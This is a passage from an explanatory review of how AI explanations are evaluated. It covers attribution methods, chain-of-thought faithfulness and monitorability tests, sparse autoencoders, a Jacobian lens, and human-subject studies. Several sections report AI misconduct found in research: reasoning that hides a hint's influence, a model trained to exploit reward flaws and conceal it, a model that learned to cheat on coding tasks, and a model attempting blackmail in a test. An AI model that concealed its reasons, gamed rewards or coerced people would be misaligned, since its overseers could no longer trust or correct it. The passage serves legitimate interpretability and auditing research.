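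The theorem still allows an explanation to be excellent in the region that matters. Its proof picks an input where the explanation does badly and chooses a region containing that input, which may be far from the applicant and of no interest to her. Han and colleagues stress that once someone has specified the region that matters, the best explanation follows from it.

They also propose a check for choosing a method. If the network is linear, a method that fits linear models should recover it exactly. This amounts to a planted-truth test and has the same limitation, because it covers only networks as simple as their explanations. A method can pass it and still approximate a deep network badly.

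*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### What a shared definition would supply

Suppose researchers agreed on a definition tomorrow. Whether that would provide the missing check depends on which one they chose.

If an explanation were defined as a statement of how the score would change under a specified change to the application, researchers could check it by running the network on the changed application, as they can for counterfactuals. For a simple question, such as the effect of €1,000 less debt, that run also gives the answer, so nobody needs an attribution. A method that takes little compute would still be useful where the full answer requires too many runs, such as for the combined effect of thousands of pixels. Researchers could validate the method with extensive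 runs on a sample of questions and use it for the rest, as the hospital does with its blood test.

If researchers agreed on the stricter definition, that an explanation is a true account of the computation inside the network, they would still lack a check for ordinary networks. Running a network can't show which account of its workings is true, just as running the two programs that return the larger of two numbers can't show how each one works. Researchers would have to look inside the network with tools that themselves need validating, or rely on planted models and argue that the results carry over to ordinary ones. If an explanation had to produce understanding, they would need experiments with people.

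A definition would still help in each case. It would settle whether a linear model's coefficients or its contributions are the planted answer, and which region and question evaluators should test. *Position* treats definitions, properties and evaluations as separate challenges, each of which depends on progress in the others. Evaluators use different answer keys because they have no agreed definition. But even if everyone agreed on what the key should contain, evaluators would still lack one for an ordinary network's internal computation.

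## Explanations of large language models

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have brought two newer kinds of explanation. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The other comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a network's computation in terms people can follow. Of the conference papers surveyed in *Position*, 31% covered explanations built from concepts and 19% covered mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% for feature attribution, with some overlap. Researchers have no known correct explanation to check either newer kind against, so they again rely on tests that can contradict one another.

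### Three tests of a chain of thought

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with a language model that reads the whole file, writes a page of reasoning and recommends a decision. The model recommends approving one application. A tester then adds the line "The branch manager would refuse this one" to the file and runs the model again. It now recommends refusal, and its reasoning mentions the €14,000 of debt and the missed payment but not the manager. Researchers could test this reasoning in three ways.

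One test adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation acknowledges it. The test counts only runs in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and an explanation passes if it mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this test well known, finding that models often justified the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Another way is to edit the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a version with three dots as the filler. If $M(x_h, c)$ is the model's answer to the hinted input $x_h$ after text $c$, and $c_h$ is the text it wrote itself, the text passes when

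$$M(x_h, \text{"..."}) \neq M(x_h, c_h).$$

If the answer is the same without the text, the model apparently didn't need it.

In the third test, a reader, usually another language model, has to use the text to detect a specified behaviour, such as relying on a hint. Researchers call success at this task "monitorability".

A text can pass any of these tests and fail another:

| What happens when the manager's note is in the file | Mentions the hint? | Does editing change the answer? | Can a reader detect the influence? |
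|---|---|---|---|
| The text discusses only the debt. With dots in its place, the model approves the loan. | No | Yes | No |
| The text cites the manager's opinion. With dots in its place, the model still refuses. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The text calls the applicant sound, then abruptly too risky, with no new fact. With dots in its place, the model still refuses. | No | No | Perhaps, if the reader is suspicious |

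None of these tests compares the whole text with the whole computation. The mention test checks for one influence the tester planted, the editing test checks whether the text has any effect, and monitorability measures what a particular reader can learn from the text.

### How much depends on the hint

Much of the debate since 2025 has been about the mention test. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions for the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A single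 faithfulness rate for DeepSeek-R1 would therefore depend mostly on which hints the tester chose.

It would also depend on who decides what counts as a mention. Young applied three classifiers to 10,276 hint-influenced texts from 12 models. Based on the results, Young argues that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the mention test. They gave three small models questions with a hint towards a randomly chosen answer other than the model's original one. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag, or black squares marking the answer. At least 80% of the texts failed the mention test for every model, dataset and hint. They then ran other tests on the texts that failed. Replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. They also trained the model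 to forget one reasoning step at a time. For the same model, at least half of the texts that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

The forgetting test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. The dots test classifies a chain of thought as unfaithful under almost the same condition, so the same text can hardly ever pass both tests. Counting a chain of thought as faithful if it passes either test therefore makes chains of thought look more faithful than requiring them to pass both would.

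Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer, $x$ the question without the hint and $c$ the text the model wrote for it. They calculated

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)].$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the old text. The indirect effect is measured by leaving out the hint and substituting the text the model wrote with it. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every dataset, even though none of these texts mentioned the hint. The pattern isn't universal, since the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect in a larger model, Qwen-3-32B.

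This is good evidence that the text often affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the text is a true account of the reasons for it. A loan officer who wants to please his manager could write a memo against an applicant and then be persuaded by it. The memo would contribute to the refusal but conceal why he wrote it.

They also argue that a short text has to leave things out, so a missing hint may be a sign of incompleteness. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 samples, that chance was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. With the metadata and the black squares, more samples hardly raised it. Even the 0.9 result is of little use to a lawyer who receives only one text about a refusal. If she needs to know about the manager's note, a text that omits it is as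 bad for her as a false one.

The measurement also has a problem. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Mentions are rare, so a model can reach 80% agreement mostly by answering "no". Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts without any of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

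### Human labels as a referee

Human judgments might help decide which test is right. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects chains of thought from four models on four sets of questions, with human labels for whether each one is faithful. It compares detection methods with these labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On logic questions, inserting mistakes into the text scored between 0.06 and 0.30, depending on the model, and removing steps scored between −0.08 and 0.15. Random labels scored −0.15 on one model, so small differences between these scores mean little.

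Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined the benchmark's labels more closely. They measured each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfaithful text as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing. The benchmark's step-removal score is, for a text with $T$ steps and final answer $a^*$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(a^* \mid \text{text}) - P(a^* \mid \text{text without step } i)\big|.$$

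A high score is supposed to indicate faithfulness because it means the answer depends on the stated steps. But the AUROC was 0.349, clearly worse than guessing. Among texts with correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful texts and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that is rationalising an answer depends on every line of its argument. This is the same redundancy problem that arises in feature removal, with sentences in place of pixels.

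They also found that knowing only whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as high as that of any formula they tested, because about 69% of the texts labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Among texts with wrong answers, none of the formulas detectably beat guessing. A language model that read and rated each text did better, with AUROCs of 0.782 overall, 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

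These results don't establish that the language model is the best metric, because the labels come from people who judged faithfulness, a practice Jacovi and Goldberg advised against. If the annotators partly labelled texts by how convincing they were, a language model that reads the same texts would have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. Either the step-removal score or the labels may be measuring something other than faithfulness, and the benchmark alone can't show which.

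*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) judged its metrics by a different standard. It compared two language models that differed in how often they acknowledged hints, and checked whether the metrics ranked them in the same order as this mention test did. All the metrics separated the models, but one based on blocking a model's attention to its reasoning ranked them in the opposite order. The paper then adopted gradient-based metrics, which had given the expected order, as its main measures. Choosing metrics this way makes sense only if the mention test is valid, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

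### Scoring what a reader can detect

Evaluating monitorability avoids some of this trouble because the tester specifies what the reader should detect. A tester who inserts the manager's note knows which files contain it and can count how often the reader notices its influence. The tester still has to make choices about how to score the reader.

The note doesn't cause every refusal. Suppose the bank's model refuses 40% of applications like this one without the note and 80% with it. At least half of the refusals in files with the note are then due to the note, and a good reader should not attribute the others to it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this with

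$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of these refusals that the reader flags}}{\text{minimum share that the note caused}},\, 1\right).$$

A reader who flags 45% of the refusals scores 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. But one who flags every refusal without reading anything scores 1, because this formula doesn't penalize false alarms. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead multiplies the share of true cases that the reader flags by the share of other cases that the reader doesn't flag, so flagging everything scores 0. The paper separately measures whether the answer depends on the text.

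Evaluators also choose how to define a true case. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by the intervention only if it would not have happened otherwise. If a note shaped the model's reasoning about an applicant the model would have refused anyway, the case doesn't count, though a court might still care about the note.

A monitorability score also depends on the reader, since a more capable reader may find evidence that a weaker one misses in the same text. OpenAI reports lower monitorability for its new flagship model in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). A drop is more or less serious depending on what the reader is meant to catch.

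### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability looks inside the network instead. At each layer, a language model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, an activation vector $h$. Single numbers in it rarely have a clear meaning, because the network stores many more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

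$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b', \qquad \text{minimise } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the objective is the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ towards zero. Researchers call these entries features and label them by looking at which texts activate them. One feature might respond to mentions of debt. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Researchers check a circuit by disabling parts of the network and seeing whether the network can still perform the task.

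Reconstruction error and sparsity became the usual scores for autoencoders because they are easy to compute, but they are only proxies. A larger dictionary might improve both scores by splitting "debt" into separate features for mortgages, credit cards and student loans. An auditor who wants to know whether the model relied on debt then has to find all of those features.

Benchmarks from 2025 compared such proxies with performance on tasks. SAEBench tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better practical performance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests, among other things, whether a method can find where a network stores a particular variable. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the network's own neurons, while a method trained with labelled examples did best. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared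 ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, known as steering. Simpler baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

The steering result counts against sparse autoencoders as a tool for controlling models, but less clearly as a tool for explaining them. A prompt can make a model write about debt without showing how the model represents debt. The result on locating variables is stronger evidence against them as explanations, since finding where a network represents something is close to what the features are meant to do.

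### A lens for unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's Claude models keep a small set of representations that the models can report and reason with, while most processing happens outside that set. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

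Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For layer $\ell$, they average the effect of a small change in the activation on the final layer, over 1,000 prompts and all later positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

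A plausible list of words may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so the team tested this by intervening on the model. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, random swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% in the other two. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the intermediate word, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contains some of "8".

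They also built representations of concepts without using the lens and split each into the part that a few lens directions can express and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately in two experiments. In one, the model names something it has "thought of", and in the other, it answers two-step questions like the spider prompt.

| What they exchanged | Naming a thought: new word among the top five | Two-step question: new answer on top |
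|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part that lens directions can express | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part that lens directions can express made up only 6–7% of the variance in the first experiment and roughly 10–15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect. This result is much stronger evidence than reconstruction error, which would make the remainder look like the important part because it contains most of the variance.

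The first column is partly true by construction, as the paper acknowledges, because the lens looks for directions that affect the model's output. The effect on reasoning is more informative, but it was weaker in a broader test. When the team exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 different questions, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the exchange was made at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected beforehand. Exchanges of number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a way that the lens misses.

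The account is also incomplete as an explanation. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word list matched what the model would report but did not show what it used to write the next sentence. People also have to interpret the words. When the team told a model not to think about something while copying a sentence, "damn" appeared near the top of the list in 82% of trials. They tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but note that they have not shown that the failure caused the word to appear.

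Outside checks are at an early stage. Anthropic invited experts to comment on its report, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

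Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to look for unfaithful chains of thought in open models. They trained a classifier on how lens readings change across layers and over the course of a text, then compared its results with the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. With the model Qwen3, one version of the classifier had a balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is guessing) ranging from 0.603 on hard biology questions to 0.764 on questions about common misconceptions. A language model used as a judge scored between 0.444 and 0.673 on the four sets of questions, although a judge had done best in Angdembay and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. Results evidently depend on the judge and its instructions, so "language model as judge" isn't a single metric either. On logic questions, the lens scored 0.713, barely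 above the 0.709 of a simpler method that traces how the answer develops. A classifier trained on human labels also learns any errors in them.

### Finding a behaviour that someone planted

Researchers can also train a model to behave badly in a specific way and test whether investigators can discover the behavior. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that rates its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

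This comes closer to a formalised metric than anything else in this section. The target is explicit because the experimenters planted it, anyone can understand the score, and scoring doesn't require agreement on what an explanation is. Experimenters can also test whether an explanation tool adds anything to ordinary questioning by giving the tool to one team and not to another.

That comparison is essential because investigators can succeed without any explanation of the network. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' study used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour. A team that finds the objective in a training document has learned what the model does, but not how. Conversely, a faithful account of one circuit won't help if the planted behaviour depends on a different one.

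Gurnee and colleagues tried their lens on the same model. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on every type of prompt, even a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and an older version of the lens found neither. The result is encouraging, but the team already knew the objective when they chose which words to count. An investigator who didn't know it would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

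Their other test used a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained first on documents describing ways to cheat, and then with rewards on programming tasks, where it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the answer. These words were already prominent after training on the documents alone, so the lens may have picked up an early disposition to cheat, or just the subject of the documents. Testing a model trained on documents that describe cheating and condemn it would help to distinguish these explanations.

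Some evidence comes from a model in which nobody had planted a behaviour. In a test scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could resort to blackmail, the lens showed words such as "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. The lens reading led to a prediction about behaviour that the team could check.

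It is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to others, and Angdembay and colleagues found reason for caution. They produced unfaithful chains of thought in two ways, by instructing models to answer first and justify afterwards, and by using hints to change the answer. They then trained detectors on the models' activations for each kind. Detectors trained on the instructed cases did not pick out the texts that people had labelled unfaithful. Those trained on hints did in some settings, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Both kinds of planted case seem equally reasonable in advance, so a developer who tried only one would not have known that the choice mattered.

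## Whether explanations help people understand and decide

The audits of planted behaviours tested what skilled investigators could do with an explanation. Most researchers who study how explanations affect people use simpler measures. They ask people how much they like or trust an explanation, test whether people can predict the model's outputs, or check whether people make better decisions with the model's help. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

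### Satisfaction and trust ratings

A questionnaire is the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate statements such as "I trust this system" from 1 to 5, and the score is the average. If a bank's loan officers give counterfactuals an average of 4.1 and attributions an average of 3.6, they like the counterfactuals better, but the scores don't show whether they understand the network.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both how well people think they understand a model and how well they do on a test, since comparing the two reveals over- and underconfidence. They also distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A loan officer may follow the network without trusting it, for instance because her manager insists. Researchers can observe reliance, but they mostly depend on questionnaires to measure trust, and at least one popular questionnaire mixes trust with other concepts.

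*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ratings predict performance. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the explanations showed four similar meals, and the other half listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations.

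| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) among people predicting the AI's answer | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Accuracy of those predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) among people making their own decisions | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy of their decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of their decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when the explanations showed similar meals, and 62% preferred that version. Among those who made their own decisions, 63% preferred explanations that listed ingredients, although they corrected more of the AI's errors when shown similar meals. A designer who relied on those preferences would have chosen the explanation that helped people correct fewer errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. This is a strength of their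 work, because XAI has few replication studies, as Nava Tintarev noted at the Dagstuhl seminar.

Buçinca and colleagues think the ratings reversed because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking also made them study the explanations. The theory is plausible, but 11 people is a small group, and the two experiments also differed because people who predicted the AI's answer knew the true fat content of each meal.

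### Predicting the model's outputs

To measure what explanations add to simulatability, people's ability to predict the model's outputs, a researcher subtracts how well people do without them:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}.$$

If loan officers predict 70% of the network's outputs unaided and 78% with explanations, the gain is 8 points.

People can do well on such a test without understanding the model. If the model is usually right, someone who knows the correct answers will predict most of its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore chose examples on which the model was wrong half the time. They tested five explanation methods on 32 students, with one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students gave 2,166 responses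 in two kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again.
- In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They then made the prediction again with an explanation of the original output.

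Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, and a method that compares the input with a typical past case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. Both estimates have 95% confidence intervals of about 9 points either way. Combining several explanations did not reliably help, although the students rated the combination among the best.

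Even these two results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, grouping the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test. If no method had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance. All the students also took the test first without explanations and then with them, so some of the gain may come from practice. A group that took the test twice without explanations would have shown how much practice improved scores.

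The film reviews help show why explanations failed. The model rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and one method gave that word as the reason. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", the model rated the review negative. The explanation identified what was sufficient for a positive rating, but the students needed to know what would happen without the word. Tests of faithfulness also distinguish sufficient features from necessary ones.

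Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not detectably predict success. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A weak relationship is still possible, but the ratings clearly could not replace the test.

Some students struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples, which they could not consult during the test. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternated between learning and testing to reduce this problem. A low score in forward simulation may therefore reflect poor memory as well as poor explanations. Two laboratories can also measure different gains for the same method if only one lets people look back at the examples.

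### When the explanation gives away the answer

The loan officers' 8-point gain shows little about whether they understand the network if each explanation begins "The network refused this applicant because". They can then read the output from the explanation without learning how the network treats debt. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people on different examples from the ones they learned from, but not when the explanation is about the output people have to predict.

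Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for explanations written in ordinary language. They call an explanation leaking if an observer can tell the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. They calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the plain average of the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}).$$

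Suppose the loan officers predict 100 outputs, and 80 of the explanations leak.

| | Outputs | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) | +15 points |
| Non-leaking explanations | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 (50%) | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 78 (78%) | +8 points |

The adjusted score is (15 − 20)/2 = −2.5 points. The explanations helped people only when they revealed the answer, and misled them otherwise.

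Hase and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used a language model as the observer and tested explanations on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With one method of writing explanations, the observer predicted 93.7% of the outputs correctly, but the adjusted score was −15.8. Explanations written by people had an adjusted score of 4.3.

Leaking isn't necessarily a fault, because it is hard to give a good reason for a conclusion without revealing it. About 97% of the human explanations for this task leaked. But when so many leak, the remaining 3% determine half the corrected score, so a few unusual cases can change it a lot.

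Replacing people with a language model makes the metric easier to compute, but it may then measure something else. Three of the researchers acted as observers for 600 examples. Their judgements of which explanations leaked correlated with the language model's at 0.53, but the correlation was only 0.29 for the gain on individual examples. People were better at predicting answers that other people had given, while the language model was better at predicting another model's outputs.

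Hase and colleagues also collected 902 quality ratings from online workers, but the ratings did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so human ratings may largely reward explanations that state the conclusion clearly.

Simulated observers may still be useful for deciding which explanations to test on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared trained algorithms with human participants on three tasks, including Hase and Bansal's forward simulation. The algorithms did better with explanations that people could use than with those they could not. If an algorithm does poorly with an explanation, that is probably a good reason to drop it, because boredom or forgotten examples can't be the cause. A good result is weaker evidence, since people may not notice what the algorithm found.

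### Following the model only when it is right

A loan officer doesn't need to predict the network if she can tell when to overrule it. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. It therefore needs two numbers:

$$F = \Pr(\text{person follows} \mid \text{model right}), \qquad O = \Pr(\text{person overrules} \mid \text{model wrong}).$$

Someone who always follows the model accepts all of its correct advice (F = 100%) but overrules none of its errors (O = 0%). Someone who ignores it may overrule most of its errors but will also reject much of its good advice.

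In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, each question had two possible answers, so the accuracy figures give both numbers directly. With similar meals, F was 78% and O was 63%. With ingredient lists, F was 81% and O was 48%. If the model is right a share $a$ of the time, people's overall accuracy is

$$aF + (1-a)O.$$

At the simulated AI's 75% accuracy, people's overall accuracy is 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 77% and 79%, and the lists would be better. The best explanation can therefore depend on how often the model errs. This example doesn't show that lists suit accurate models, because people's accuracy when the AI was right, 78% and 81%, differed by little enough to be chance. The bank also has to decide whether a wrong refusal is worse than a bad loan before it can combine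 the two numbers into one score.

Researchers often measure reliance without asking whether it is appropriate. They may count how often people switch to the model's answer after giving their own. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the person's final estimate. Someone who first values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The figure is the same whether the apartment sold for $1,200,000 or $700,000.

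*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both how well people could predict a model's output and how much they relied on it. In four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All groups received the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

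People who saw the formula with two facts were better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw a longer list of facts and no formula. Doing so could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model's predictions were better than the participants' own.

Showing people the formula could even do harm. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who didn't. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

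Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. When they added a message saying that the apartment was unusual, the harm essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better in another experiment, where everyone estimated the prices before seeing the model. The harm may therefore come from how the screen directs attention, and the evidence for it comes largely from one unusual apartment. The evidence that the formula did not improve reliance is stronger, since it comes from ordinary apartments in several experiments. Being able to predict a model's output evidently does not ensure that people use the model well.

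Experiments with professionals have also been discouraging. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with heatmaps on the chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference was not statistically significant, so the heatmaps gave the clinicians little protection, if any, against the biased model.

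*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found similar results in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and adding explanations made no significant difference. Some explanations may still help, since this average covers very different tasks and explanations, but a developer who claims such a benefit needs to show it for the task in question.

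Measuring appropriate reliance also requires knowing when the model was wrong. Experimenters can use cases with known outcomes, but when a loan officer overrules the network and refuses a loan, the bank can't see whether the applicant would have repaid, so it can't tell whether she was right to overrule it.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation, such as "The network refused this application because its score was too low," looks like an explanation but carries no information. Researchers use placebos to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation.

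In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations using chess puzzles. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles and received a recommended move when they went wrong. One group saw only the move. Another also saw a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group got useful information, such as that the move attacked both the king and a rook. Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help, and scored higher for using fewer moves and less time.

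| | No explanation | Placebo | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average score in the test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the test, the group with useful explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, but not significantly better than the group without explanations.

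The choice of control group therefore matters. Comparing a useful explanation with no explanation combines two effects:

$$\text{useful} - \text{none} = (\text{useful} - \text{placebo}) + (\text{placebo} - \text{none}).$$

In the practice scores, the explanation's advantage over no explanation was 0.007, the sum of −0.004 from its content and 0.011 from getting some explanation, so none of the advantage came from the content. In the test scores, the advantage was 0.019, the sum of 0.027 from the content and −0.008 from getting some explanation, so comparing with no explanation made the content look less useful than it was. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, but they show how a control group without explanations can make an explanation look either better or worse than it is.

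The study's data do not support the claim in its abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality, because satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups. With about 30 people in each group, the data do not show that the groups were equally satisfied either. An earlier small study by Eiband and colleagues did find that placebos raised trust about as much as real explanations. The chess study's test scores also have weaknesses. The researchers discarded 163 of 371 attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, and the screen briefly blurred when an explanation appeared, which slowed down both groups that received one. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the results are weak evidence about any particular XAI method.

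Even so, the problem makes other experiments harder to interpret. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people were right 68% of the time with the AI's answers alone and 74% with explanations added. Without a placebo group, nobody can tell how much of that 6-point gain came from the information in the explanations. When the AI was wrong, results differed between the two types of explanation. That difference is better evidence that their content or form mattered, because everyone in that comparison received an explanation.

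### How often researchers test explanations on people

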